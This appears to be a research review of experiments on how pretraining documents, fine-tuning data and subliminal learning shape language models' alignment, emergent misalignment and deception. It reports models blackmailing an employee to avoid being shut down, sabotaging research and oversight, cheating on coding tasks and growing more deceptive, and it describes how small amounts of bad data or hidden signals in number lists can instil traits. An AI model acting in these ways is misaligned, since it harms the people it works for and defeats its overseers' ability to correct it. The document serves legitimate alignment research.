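Filtering is also hard to interpret because it changed so much of the data. The blocklist removed technical papers on machine learning and neutral news about AI along with stories of dangerous machines, and other web text replaced them. The improvement could come from removing negative portrayals, from leaving the model with little idea of what an AI is, or from the replacement text. Tice and colleagues reply that they deliberately removed too much to avoid missing relevant text, and that the filtered model performs about as well on general benchmarks. A general loss of ability is therefore an unlikely explanation, but the benchmark results don't distinguish between the other three. A better test would remove only the negative portrayals from one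 model's data and an equal amount of neutral text about AI from another's.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) describes a partial replication using the same documents. The models ranked in the same order on these scenarios, with smaller gaps between them, but did not differ consistently on more realistic tests.

### How far the effect transfers

Even if the documents caused the whole change, this is near transfer, because the documents and the test share a subject. They differ more in form, since the model learned from articles and textbook chapters that describe an AI in the third person, and in the test it had to choose an action as an AI. That is more interesting than learning to answer multiple-choice questions from other multiple-choice questions, but it does not show that text about one subject can change a model's values in general.

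Stories about good AI systems had much less effect than the scenario documents. One experiment used 881 million tokens of public-domain fiction rewritten to include a kindly AI, such as a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a steadfast AI companion. Another used 28,872 stories about a virtuous being with an invented name, which helped somewhat when the prompt told the model that it was that being. Tice and colleagues think the stories were less effective because they are mostly plot and scenery, with perhaps a twentieth as much direct description of how the character behaves, by their estimate. They also acknowledge that the main reason may be that the scenario documents closely match the test.

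If so many stories about good AI systems do little to improve a model's choices, science fiction about evil ones may do little to worsen them. Essays that explain step by step why an AI would deceive its developers are more like the effective documents, so they may have more influence than science fiction. The experiments did not test the two kinds of text separately.

Personality tests covered situations further from AI safety, such as whether to ruin someone's business in revenge. Before post-training, the model trained with aligned documents scored lower on manipulativeness and psychopathy than the default model. Post-training removed most of these differences, and broad traits such as openness and agreeableness hardly varied between models at any stage. The filtered model scored worse than the default on the negative traits before post-training, although it had done better on the scenarios.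 Tice and colleagues suggest that it had learned little about how an AI system should behave and therefore answered closer to chance.

The evidence on honesty is limited too. Many of the scenarios involve deception, but the researchers did not establish what the models believed, which Ren, Agarwal and colleagues did in their test of lying. A model that picks the honest one of two options in a fictional scenario, such as reporting a security flaw, could still make false statements under pressure in a real conversation.

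## Whether the effect survives later training

In experiments by Tice and colleagues, models trained on documents about well-behaved AI still picked far fewer misaligned actions after post-training. However, that post-training did not include reinforcement learning, which companies now use heavily to teach models to code and to carry out long tasks with tools. Later training can demonstrate the behavior that the documents describe, contradict it, or do neither. Experiments published in 2026 cover all three cases, which accounts for much of the disagreement between their results.

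### Gaps in safety training

In 2025, Anthropic reported that AI models from across the industry sometimes behaved badly in fictional dilemmas. In one, an AI agent reads a company's email and learns that an employee named Kyle is having an affair and is about to wipe the agent. Some models, including Anthropic's Claude 4, blackmailed him.

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, considered whether post-training had accidentally rewarded such behavior, either in the safety training itself or in training on other tasks. They favor a different explanation, that Claude 4's safety training did not cover a model acting on its own through a company's email, because the vast majority of it consisted of conversations in which the model had no tools. They think the model instead relied on what it had learned in pretraining, so it treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic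 story and continued it with the behavior that its pretraining text made likely for an AI character.

In a scenario about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the AI character had a randomly chosen name than when it was named Claude. Safety training seems to have associated good behavior with the character Claude, and using another name weakens that association. The model still misbehaved quite often when the character was named Claude, so the name is only part of the explanation.

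The renaming test supports the idea of a gap, but it can't show which texts filled it. Kutasov and colleagues write that the model "most likely" learned its expectations from science fiction. This is an inference, because they did not train a model without science fiction for comparison. Ordinary thrillers also contain blackmail, so they could be a source too. When Grosse and colleagues looked for the training texts that most influenced an assistant's refusal to be shut down, the second most influential was about a man dying of thirst. Tice and colleagues came closest to a direct test by training a model on filtered data, but their model was much smaller, and the filter removed nearly all text about AI, factual as well as fictional.

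### Fiction and principles before post-training

If a model's default behavior comes from pretraining, more text of the right kind should improve it. Kutasov and colleagues had a language model write stories about AI characters that follow Claude's constitution, Anthropic's description of the character and values it wants Claude to have. They trained a base model on 14 million tokens of these stories and then on ordinary chat transcripts. The resulting model misbehaved significantly less often in the dilemmas than a model trained without the stories, although the stories were not about blackmail or anything similar.

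A larger collection, which combined documents about the constitution with stories, lowered the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent. The model acts through tools in these tests, so the result is stronger evidence about behavior than the answers to two-choice questions that Tice and colleagues measured. It also contrasts with their finding that stories about good AI systems had little effect. The difference may be due to the stories' content, since Tice and colleagues suspected that theirs said too little about how the character behaves, while many of Anthropic's narrate the character's reasoning. About 12,000 of Anthropic's stories show an AI with good psychological habits, such as setting boundaries and staying calm in difficult conversations. Adding these to the other documents cut misaligned behavior by a factor of 1.3 to 3. Kutasov and colleagues don't know whether the habits matter or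 whether any stories about a kind and ethical AI would work as well.

To test whether the effect lasts, Kutasov and colleagues prepared four versions of a small Claude model, three of which had trained on constitution documents. They then ran reinforcement learning on tasks that target harmlessness. The three versions trained on documents kept their advantage throughout. The conditions were favorable because the rewards encouraged the same conduct as the documents. The researchers do not claim that documents would stop a model from learning to cheat on tasks that reward cheating.

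The version without documents also improved during reinforcement learning. The researchers take this as evidence that post-training had not caused the blackmail. But they used only tasks aimed at harmlessness, so rewards for coding or other work may still have encouraged it.

#### Advice instead of rehearsal

Kutasov and colleagues also compared kinds of chat data that could close the gap directly. They fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on several datasets and averaged its rate of misaligned actions over three dilemmas: blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

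| Fine-tuning data | Tokens | Misaligned actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 22% |
| Good behavior in near-copies of the test | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with more ethical reasoning | 30 million | 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma | 3 million | 1% |

Every example in the first dataset shows an assistant resisting a temptation much like those in the test, yet the rate barely fell. To get answers with more ethical reasoning, the researchers generated them with extra instructions, such as to be open about uncertainty and opposed to deception, then removed the instructions before training.

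In the advice dataset, the user faces the dilemma and the assistant only discusses it, without tools. Training on this dataset matched the largest set of near-copies with about one twenty-eighth of the tokens, and led to better behavior on a broader set of automated tests. The result depended on the quality of the answers, which Claude had rewritten to fit the constitution. Without the rewriting, the rate was 19 percent.

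Training a model on near-copies of a test is risky because it can lower the model's misbehavior score on that test without improving its behavior elsewhere. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had trained on such scenarios, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test. But in unfamiliar situations it still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not trained on those scenarios.

The advice data is post-training data, so its success is only weak evidence about pretraining. It does show that a few million well-chosen tokens can change a model a lot late in training. This is encouraging for developers who control post-training, but it also suggests that a small amount of bad data could do a lot of damage.

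### Later training on other subjects

OpenAI tested whether the effect survives post-training that has nothing to do with alignment. The researchers took a base model the size of o4-mini, one of the company's smaller reasoning models, and trained copies on 230,000 of the documents by Tice and colleagues, about 340 million tokens. One copy received aligned documents and another misaligned ones. All the models then learned mathematics, coding and question answering through fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The researchers left out safety training so that it would not hide the documents' effect.

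The researchers concluded that the effects tend to disappear after reasoning training, although the expected differences remained on questions close to the documents. In conversations, both copies did at least as well as a model trained on neither set, even the copy trained on documents about misaligned AI. The researchers suggest that documents of either kind may make alignment a more prominent subject for the model. If so, the documents would have taught the model about alignment without giving it a lasting tendency to act either way.

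In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) studied compassion for animals because ordinary safety training seldom covers it. They started with the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model, already trained to follow instructions, and trained one copy on about 2,500 synthetic documents. The documents, many of them institutional reports, described AI assistants as naturally developing empathy for nonhuman beings. They trained another copy on a similar number of questions about animals with compassionate answers. The test had 26 questions on subjects such as farming and urban planning, and a language model graded the answers on up to 13 criteria.

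| Unrelated instruction examples added afterward | Documents | Questions and answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.8% | 40.4% |
| 2,500 | 47.9% | 41.7% |
| 5,000 | 52.2% | 51.7% |

The documents had a large advantage at first, but most of it was gone after training on 2,500 unrelated examples. After 5,000, the difference was not statistically significant. Both scores rose between 2,500 and 5,000 examples, although the examples had nothing to do with animals, so some of the score may reflect general skill at answering such questions. The documents supplied about 27 times as many tokens to learn from as the answers did, so the initial advantage may come from quantity as much as from format.

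Brazilek and Tidmarsh added documents to a model that had already learned to follow instructions, and they suggest this is why their effect faded while that of Tice and colleagues lasted. This can't be the whole explanation, because compassion also fell sharply in a separate experiment that started from a base model. The amount of text may also explain the difference. Tice and colleagues used at least 500 million tokens of synthetic documents, about a hundred times as many as Brazilek and Tidmarsh.

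Models trained on documents about animals also showed more compassion toward people than models trained on documents about urban density, and this difference did remain after instruction tuning. However, the test for compassion toward people had only 15 questions.

### Later training that contradicts the documents

*Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) is the most systematic attempt to undo the effect. It uses an invented world in which an AI clerk assigns crews to trading voyages by one of two rules. Under Coin, the clerk picks the crew with the lowest total price. Under the Charter, it ignores price. It first excludes crews that lack the necessary skill or specialty or have already made three voyages that week, then picks the crew with the fewest voyages that year, breaking ties in a fixed order.

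Training had three stages:

1. The researchers trained a base model on invented paperwork, such as memos and incident reports, about clerks that follow one of the rules. They mixed in an equal amount of ordinary text. A control model received only ordinary text.
2. They fine-tuned each model to follow instructions.
3. They fine-tuned it on 8,192 crew assignments, each with a bare answer and no explanation.

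In the basic version, every assignment in the third stage is ambiguous: both rules lead to the same crew. In one example, the voyage has difficulty 4, and only a crew called Kest has enough skill. Kest is also the cheapest crew, at 405 coins, and the next cheapest costs 510. A model can learn to answer "Kest" for either reason. The test then uses assignments where the two rules lead to different crews.

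The largest model, GLM-4.5-Air (110 billion parameters), trained on 190 million tokens of paperwork (four passes over 47.5 million tokens). The table shows how often each version picked the Charter's crew.

| Paperwork | All assignments follow the Charter | All ambiguous | 164 changed to favor Coin | 164 changed to favor the Charter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charter | 98% | 90% | 13% | 92% |
| None (control) | 98% | 37% | 5% | 77% |
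| Coin | 92% | 5% | 0% | 38% |

When the assignments were ambiguous, the paperwork largely determined what the model learned from them. Changing 164 of the 8,192 assignments nearly erased that effect. The Charter model then picked the Charter's crew 13 percent of the time, 8 percentage points more than the control.

The 164 changed assignments make up just 2 percent of the total, but they were the only ones that could teach the model which rule to prefer, because the other 8,028 fit both rules. All 164 favored the same rule. They had a large effect on the control model as well, lowering its rate from 37 to 5 percent or raising it to 77, depending on which rule they favored. The experiment shows that a few direct demonstrations can outweigh many descriptions, but not that 2 percent of bad data would undo training in which the other 98 percent clearly demonstrated good behavior.

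The effect of the paperwork about Coin survived later training better. After 164 assignments that favored the Charter, the Coin model still picked the cheapest crew 46 percent of the time and the Charter's crew 38 percent, although Baines and colleagues describe the preference as reversing in both directions.

Increasing the paperwork to a billion tokens about the Charter raised the rate after the 164 changes only from 13 percent to 17. Two smaller models, with 12 and 27 billion parameters, showed the same pattern, but the paperwork had no effect on a model with 4 billion. After purely ambiguous training, the Charter model kept choosing the Charter's crew as that crew became more expensive, but after training with the changed assignments, its choices shifted toward the cheaper crew. Most of these results come from a single training run per condition.

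#### A partial defense

Baines and colleagues also repeated experiments from *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026). The method trains a model on documents about the principles it should follow and the reasons for them, then fine-tunes it on examples of aligned behavior. In the original experiments, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model misbehaved 68 percent of the time in dilemmas like the one about Kyle. Fine-tuning alone lowered the rate to 48 percent, and training on the documents before fine-tuning lowered it to 5 percent. For the newer Qwen3, the rates were 54, 14 and 7 percent, so the documents added much less.

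The replication then replaced some of the aligned examples with misaligned ones. The next table shows the rates for Qwen2.5.

| Misaligned examples in fine-tuning | With documents | Without documents |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6% | 44% |
| 2 percent | 31% | 65% |

Here the remaining 98 percent of the examples did demonstrate good behavior, and the documents still helped a great deal, but they did not prevent the damage. When 20 percent of the examples were misaligned, the model trained on the documents misbehaved 67 percent of the time, as often as the original model. Qwen3 returned to its original rate only when 80 percent were misaligned.

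A further experiment asked whether documents change what a model learns from later examples, or merely add an effect of their own. The documents linked a liking for cream cheese either to affordability or to America, and the later examples showed an assistant that likes cream cheese. If the documents shape the later learning, they should have a greater effect on the broader value when such examples follow. Write $T$ for the strength of that value, with the first sign showing whether the model received the documents and the second whether it received the examples. The test is then whether

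$$[T(+,+)-T(-,+)]-[T(+,-)-T(-,-)] > 0.$$

We subtracted the documents' effect without the examples from their effect when the examples followed. Across six models and two values, the difference was clearly positive in six of twelve cases, marginally positive in one, and indistinguishable from zero in five. Documents can therefore affect later learning, but they don't do so reliably in models of this size.

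### Rules that no example demonstrates

Training on principles is appealing largely because developers can't demonstrate good behavior in every situation. Baines and colleagues tested this kind of training with the Charter's seven clauses for choosing a crew. The paperwork covered all seven, but the fine-tuning assignments depended on only five. All of these assignments followed the Charter, so none contradicted the paperwork.

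The models learned the five demonstrated clauses almost perfectly with or without the paperwork. On the other two clauses, the paperwork raised the rate of correct choices from 19 to 53 percent in GLM-4.5-Air and from 26 to 37 percent in the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3. These gains show that some of the paperwork's content carried over, but far too little for a rule that has to hold every time.

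Even this carry-over depended partly on examples. About half of the paperwork contains worked cases, and when the researchers replaced those on the two clauses with general descriptions, the gain shrank in both models. In a related experiment with ambiguous assignments, they removed the worked cases for all the clauses from a 12-billion-parameter model's paperwork. The rate of Charter choices was then 37 percent, compared with 22 percent in the control and 65 percent with the full paperwork. Some of the benefit of such documents may therefore come from the worked cases in them.

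Training that never calls for a behavior can also weaken it. In a second invented setting, models trained on documents about "Python 4", a fictional version of Python with rules such as ending every line with two semicolons. They then trained on about a thousand examples, most of them programs that used four of the rules and never needed four others. GLM-4.5-Air's use of the four unneeded rules fell from 75 to 50 percent, and a 12-billion-parameter Gemma 4 model's fell from 48 to 9 percent. Models that had never trained on the documents hardly used these rules, so the documents still had some effect.

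#### Talk that stays the same

The 164 changed assignments had almost no effect on how the GLM model talked about the Charter. It did about as well as the unchanged version on a quiz about the clauses, and recited them about as readily when asked how it would choose a crew. When questions about other subjects set a fairness rule against a cheaper option, it favored the rule about as often. But in actual assignments it usually picked the cheapest crew, a change that asking about its principles would not have revealed.

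A similar gap appeared under reinforcement learning. In a Gemma 4 model that answered without reasoning, the paperwork's advantage over the control shrank to 8 points when training used rewards on ambiguous assignments instead of example answers. In a version that reasoned before answering, the reasoning often discussed the Charter, sometimes in phrases the model could only have learned from the paperwork, but the model then chose the cheapest crew.

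This matters for honesty as well as values, because a model's account of its own principles may be sincere and still predict its behavior poorly. None of these tests established what the model believed about its own behavior, so they can't show whether it was being dishonest.

### How both kinds of results can hold

Training on an example that fits two motives equally well doesn't favor either one. The model will then probably follow whichever motive it already leans toward, and documents can create that leaning. This explains why the documents mattered so much when all the examples were ambiguous. If every example clearly demonstrates the right choice, documents add little for that kind of choice, and the control model reached 98 percent without them. Documents should therefore help most when later examples favor the right behavior but don't cover every situation.

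Anthropic's experiments fit this description, because the chat data and rewards encouraged the same conduct as the constitution but lacked situations like the one with Kyle. OpenAI's post-training taught mathematics and code, which did not reinforce the documents, and the animal study's instruction data was similarly unrelated. In those cases, a disposition may survive only if ordinary training happens not to disturb it. When later examples contradict the documents, as the 164 assignments did, the model mostly follows the examples.

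The studies also differ in other ways that could matter. Anthropic's documents were about Claude, a character that the rest of post-training developed further, whereas the trading clerks appeared only in the paperwork. Baines and colleagues used published methods and expect that leading companies have more effective ones. A direct test would use Anthropic's documents and models and vary only the later training, for example by adding tasks that reward deception.

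Developers can't assume their post-training is consistent. A coding task that accidentally rewards cheating on its tests gives the model an example of cheating, and the model may train on that task thousands of times. Even a small share of such tasks could matter if they are the only ones in which high rewards don't depend on honest work.

Other studies from 2026 report partial success. Google DeepMind's *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* describes training Gemini 3 Flash on documents about its good traits and then on conversations that demonstrate them. The conversations improved behavior on all four safety tests. The documents helped on most of them, and often added to the effect of the conversations. The team had first spent weeks without success, and early versions could list the traits but did not reliably show them in conversation. *Inoculation Midtraining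 with Learned Neologisms* (O'Brien, Young and colleagues, 2026) found that midtraining can influence which properties a model carries over from later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, though the result depended on the training settings, model size and cues in the prompt. According to Baines and colleagues, *Constitutional Midtraining* (Cho, Tice and colleagues, 2026) found benefits in several settings, but weaker ones when the model was under pressure or later fine-tuning conflicted with the documents. OpenAI's study reported that the effects vanished after reasoning training, but none of these three did.

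### Whether earlier data lasts longer

Most of these experiments added documents after pretraining, when most of a model's behavior has already formed. Research on ordinary skills suggests that they survive later training better when the model is exposed to the relevant data earlier. In *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*, Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026) trained models with 135 million parameters on about 10 billion tokens of web text, then on music data, and finally on chemistry. In some runs, they also mixed part of the music data into the web text. They measured how well each model predicted new music data before and after the chemistry training.

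Before the chemistry training, the amount of music data in pretraining made almost no difference, because all the models had later trained on music until they stopped improving. After the chemistry training, the models that had seen more music data in pretraining had forgotten less. A developer who tested the models only before the chemistry training would have missed this benefit.

These models had also seen more music in total, so the researchers ran a second comparison in which every model saw each piece of music data exactly once. Moving more of this data into pretraining made a model worse at music at first but better after the chemistry training. The best plan depends on whether someone will train the model further, and the researchers recommend dividing the data between the two stages. Early exposure also helped when they replaced music or chemistry with instruction data, and in models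 with one billion parameters. *Mix Early, Forget Less* (2026) reports the same benefit when the relevant data makes up only a few percent of the pretraining mixture. The paper describes very similar experiments, so it is probably not independent confirmation.

Feng, Ghosal and colleagues propose that a model that learns a skill alongside general text stores it in more specialized features, which later updates are less likely to disturb. If the same holds for dispositions, the effects of documents about AI behavior would last longer when developers spread the documents through pretraining. But predicting music is very different from resisting a temptation to deceive, and chemistry text does not contradict music the way rewards for cheating contradict honesty. The little evidence about AI behavior is mixed. Tice and colleagues found that aligned documents worked almost as well after post-training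 when they came only at the very end as when they were present throughout.

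## Fine-tuning on narrow data that changes behavior elsewhere

Fine-tuning a model on 164 crew assignments reversed its preference between two trading rules, but changed only how it assigned crews. Other small fine-tuning sets have changed models' behavior on subjects that none of the examples mention. The best-known case used computer code, a kind of training data that many developers expected to improve reasoning in general.

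### Insecure code and two controls

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. *Nature* published the study in January 2026. According to a press summary from Nature Asia, the original model rarely wrote insecure code, while the fine-tuned one did so more than 80 percent of the time. The fine-tuned model also began to praise dictators and recommend crimes when asked about topics unrelated to code (Nadaf, 2026, *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*). Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment.

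The test questions are open-ended. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) gives examples such as "I feel bored" and an offer to grant the model one wish. A judge model rates each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence, which excludes gibberish. On eight questions that Betley and colleagues had selected, about 20 percent of the answers were misaligned, compared with none from the original model. On 48 questions fixed in advance, the rate was 6 percent. The lower figure is the safer guide to how widely the behavior spread, because nobody could have chosen those questions for their striking answers.

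The rate also depends on the model. Nature Asia reports that the effect also appeared in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba. When Nadaf trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on the insecure code, only 1.8 to 5.2 percent of its answers to the eight questions were misaligned.

Betley and colleagues used two controls to narrow down the cause. Models trained on secure code did not become misaligned, so fine-tuning on code is not enough to produce the effect. The broad misalignment also largely disappeared when the user in the training examples asked for the same insecure code as material for a security course.

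The second control is important for anyone who chooses data by domain. Both versions contain the same programs, so sorting by subject or format would put them in the same category. They differ in what the answer implies about the assistant. An assistant that slips a flaw into an unsuspecting user's code is acting against that user, while one that gives a teacher flawed code on request is helping. The model apparently learned something about the intent behind the code and applied it elsewhere.

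Nadaf's results complicate this explanation. The 14-billion-parameter model gave misaligned answers 4.5 to 8.0 percent of the time after training on the teaching version, slightly more often than after training on the insecure version. By a finer measure, the insecure version did have the larger effect, as expected. At the first training step, it pushed the model further toward misaligned answers than the teaching version did for 69 percent of the test prompts. But the difference was small, and a step on ordinary chat data pushed the model further still. Intent seems to matter when the code is the same, but the evidence for its effect on actual answers comes mainly from larger models.

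### Bad advice and the distance between domains

Fine-tuning on data other than code can also cause emergent misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) generated 6,000 user questions in each of eight domains, including health, law and personal finance. They fine-tuned separate copies of GPT-4o on correct answers, obviously wrong answers and subtly wrong answers. Every set of wrong answers led to broad misalignment, while the correct answers did not. For example, a model trained on bad advice about car maintenance suggested robbing a bank when a user asked how to make money quickly.

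Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones, which were often so absurd that the model learned to be satirical. Wrong advice also had a larger effect than insecure code. Wang and colleagues attribute this to how they produced the data, not to anything special about code. Models trained on code tend to answer in code, which doesn't count as misaligned on the test.

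Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, measured how far unsafe advice spreads from one domain to another. They fine-tuned five models on unsafe advice about medicine or extreme sports, with many different training settings, and tested them on subjects such as cooking, cybersecurity and home repairs. For each pair of domains, the rates roughly followed

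$$\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{out}}) \approx \alpha + \beta\,\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{in}}),$$

where $p_{\text{in}}$ is the rate of unsafe answers in the training domain and $p_{\text{out}}$ the rate in the other domain. The function $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a rate into a position on a bell curve, so that 50 percent becomes 0, 84 percent becomes 1 and 98 percent becomes 2. The slope $\beta$ measures how closely the second domain follows the first.

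Suppose $\alpha$ is −1 and $\beta$ is 0.5 (invented values). A model that gives unsafe medical advice half the time would then give unsafe advice on home repairs about 16 percent of the time. If the medical rate rose to 84 percent, the home-repair rate would rise to 31 percent.

Changing the learning rate, the length of training or the amount of regularization (constraints meant to prevent overfitting) reduced the spread mainly by weakening what the model learned in the trained domain. Training only the later layers made unsafe advice spread less relative to how strongly the model had learned it. Sycophancy, or excessive agreement with the user, spread almost one for one between subjects, whichever layers the researchers trained. The distance between two domains therefore depends partly on the behavior.

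The line is less reliable for a model left out of the fit. When Mukherjee and colleagues predicted unsafe answers for such a model, the line explained a median of 67 percent of the variation, compared with 94 percent for sycophancy. All of these tests also use requests for advice, so they cover different subjects but only one kind of task.

### Harmless facts and political views

Harmless training data can also change a model's behavior on unrelated tasks. In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (December 2025), Betley and another group of colleagues fine-tuned a model to use outdated names for birds. The model then answered unrelated questions as though it were living in the nineteenth century. These names were in current use at a particular time, and the model generalized from that.

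A similar inference may explain how a political stance on one subject spreads to others. In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026) wrote 200 questions about economics and had Claude Opus 4 answer each from a right-leaning, a left-leaning and a balanced perspective. The answers were dry and factually defensible and mentioned no parties or politicians. The researchers fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4.1 on each set of answers and tested the copies on other subjects.

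The right-leaning answers moved the model to the right on most subjects, such as criminal justice and the environment, and the left-leaning ones moved it to the left. The model even shifted on some everyday subjects, such as planning a vacation. Feng, Park and colleagues had shifted the politics of older models with partisan news and Reddit posts, but those texts covered many political subjects, and these examples covered only economics.

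Graham and colleagues also put five of the training examples in the original model's prompt instead of fine-tuning it. This moved its answers in the same direction as fine-tuning did, but much less. The original model therefore already had an association between economic views and other views, which fine-tuning amplified.

On leading questions meant to draw out extreme views, a judge model scored the answers from 0 to 1 for extremity.

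| Fine-tuning data | Questions probing far-right views | Questions probing far-left views |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| Right-leaning economics | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| Left-leaning economics | 0.17 | 0.37 |

Both models became more extreme on both sets of questions. The left-leaning model's scores were fairly consistent with a spread of ideology, but the right-leaning model scored no lower on the far-left questions than on the far-right ones. Some of the increase may therefore come from a general loss of restraint. The two models' ordinary opinions shifted in opposite directions, which is better evidence for a coherent ideology.

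Tone alone can also change a model's behavior on unrelated tasks. One model was trained on answers about food safety that were scientifically accurate but written in the style of a wellness magazine. It became less likely to challenge users who described dangerous delusions, and its score for pushing back fell from 0.74 to 0.58. Training on pseudoscientific answers lowered the score to 0.10. A filter that removed only false claims would have left the accurate answers in the training data.

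### Deception and false statements

Most of these tests combine everything from bad advice to dreams of world domination in a single rate, which makes it hard to tell what happened to honesty. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, therefore built EMERGE, a benchmark that scores eight behaviors separately, including deception and hallucination (making up facts). They fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets known to cause emergent misalignment and removed test questions from the same domain as the training data. For each behavior, they calculated

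$$\text{shift} = \frac{\text{rate after fine-tuning} - \text{rate before}}{1 - \text{rate before}}.$$

A shift of 0 means no change, and a shift of 1 means the model now shows the behavior every time. The table gives averages over the datasets. The last column is the change in the share of coherent answers.

| Model | All eight behaviors | Deception | Hallucination | Coherent answers (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
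| Ministral 3 14B | 0.57 | 0.64 | 0.73 | −23.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.45 | 0.41 | −11.1 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.24 | 0.41 | 0.32 | −26.5 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.22 | 0.59 | 0.20 | −14.2 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.22 | 0.58 | 0.27 | −16.7 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.26 | −12.9 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.08 | 0.43 | 0.00 | −0.9 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 | −0.1 |

Deception increased more consistently than any other behavior and had the largest shift for 9 of the 13 datasets. The shifts look larger than the changes in the rates because the models gave deceptive answers 46 to 70 percent of the time before fine-tuning. For Gemma 4, a shift of 0.43 means a rise of roughly 13 to 23 percentage points.

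Gemma 4 provides the clearest evidence that something other than accuracy changed. It became much more deceptive, while its hallucination rate, general ability and the coherence of its answers hardly changed. If it had only lost knowledge, it would probably have hallucinated more too. Ministral is harder to interpret because it lost nearly 7 points on tests of general ability. Qwen3.8 barely changed, possibly because the fine-tuning method left much of its unusual architecture untouched.

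Even the result for Gemma 4 does not directly measure lying, because the judges compared answers with a reference answer or known fact rather than with the answers the model gave when asked neutrally what it believed. The test by Ren, Agarwal and colleagues does make that comparison, but Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence*, object that asking a model to play a role makes it hard to distinguish deceiving someone from following instructions.

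Other experiments also suggest that honesty can change separately from overall alignment. Wang and colleagues trained a model to cheat on real programming tasks. It scored zero on their main misalignment test but became more deceptive and more willing to sabotage oversight. Compared with their models trained on bad advice, those trained on insecure code were less likely to state falsehoods but more likely to talk about gaining control.

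### Traits that pass through lists of numbers

In all of these experiments, a careful reader could find the stance or the flaw in the training data. In subliminal learning, which Alex Cloud and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2026, the data contain no visible trace of the trait. The experiment has four steps:

1. The researchers give a model, the teacher, a trait, for example by telling it in its system prompt that it loves owls.
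2. The teacher continues lists of random numbers.
3. A filter discards every answer that contains anything other than properly formatted numbers.
4. The researchers fine-tune a fresh copy of the original model, the student, on about 10,000 of the remaining answers and ask it for its favorite animal.

The student often names the teacher's favored animal. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, using teachers fine-tuned to favor owls. The original model mentioned owls in none of its 300 answers to questions about animals, while the students mentioned them in 55.6 percent of theirs. The researchers then had each student generate numbers to train a fresh copy of the original model. After ten such rounds, the rate was still 21.1 percent. They had chosen two of their three teachers because most of those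 teachers' answers passed the filter, so a typical teacher might pass on less of its preference.

#### Why a shared starting point matters

Cloud and colleagues found little transfer between models that had started training from different parameters, and they offered a mathematical reason. A simplified version goes as follows. Let the teacher and student start from the same parameters, and let $d$ be the small change that gave the teacher its trait. For a prompt $x$, let $J(x)$ be the table that lists how each output responds to each parameter. The teacher's output then differs from the student's by about $J(x)d$. If the student learns to match the teacher by minimizing the squared difference, one training step changes its parameters by

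$$\Delta = \eta\,\mathbb{E}_x\!\left[J(x)^{\top}J(x)\right]d,$$

where $\eta$ is the step size and $\mathbb{E}_x$ is an average over prompts. Multiplying this change by the teacher's gives

$$d^{\top}\Delta = \eta\,\mathbb{E}_x\!\left[\lVert J(x)d\rVert^2\right] \ge 0.$$

A square cannot be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher, whatever the prompts are about. It moves toward the teacher if the trait affects the outputs at all, even if the outputs are only numbers. The argument doesn't apply to a student with different starting parameters, because its $J(x)$ is different.

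The argument covers one small training step on the teacher's exact outputs, while real students train only on sampled numbers. It also doesn't guarantee that the student acquires the intended trait. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, Zhao and Zhong (2026) ranked 30 possible answers, such as colors or cities, by how much more likely the student became to give each one. In 75.3 percent of cases, another answer gained more than the teacher's preferred answer. For instance, a teacher that preferred emerald could make its student favor green.

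Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, tested the role of the shared starting point using small models whose pretraining differed in known ways. They compared how likely a student was to name the teacher's animal with how likely control students were to name it after training on numbers from a teacher without the trait. The table covers versions of Pythia with 160 million parameters.

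| Shared by teacher and student | Students that beat every control | Median gain among those students (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Everything (same model) | 97% | 35.3 |
| Starting parameters only | 47% | 6.0 |
| Order of the training data only | 16% | 1.9 |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 |

The effect can therefore occur without a shared starting point, but it is far weaker. The table's medians leave out students that did not beat every control, so the typical gain between different models is even smaller than those medians.

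*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) explains this through the models' internal activity. The trait shifts the teacher's activity in a particular direction, and training on the numbers shifts the student's activity in nearly the same direction. Another model represents the trait differently, so training it on the same numbers does not produce the same shift.

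#### A fragile effect

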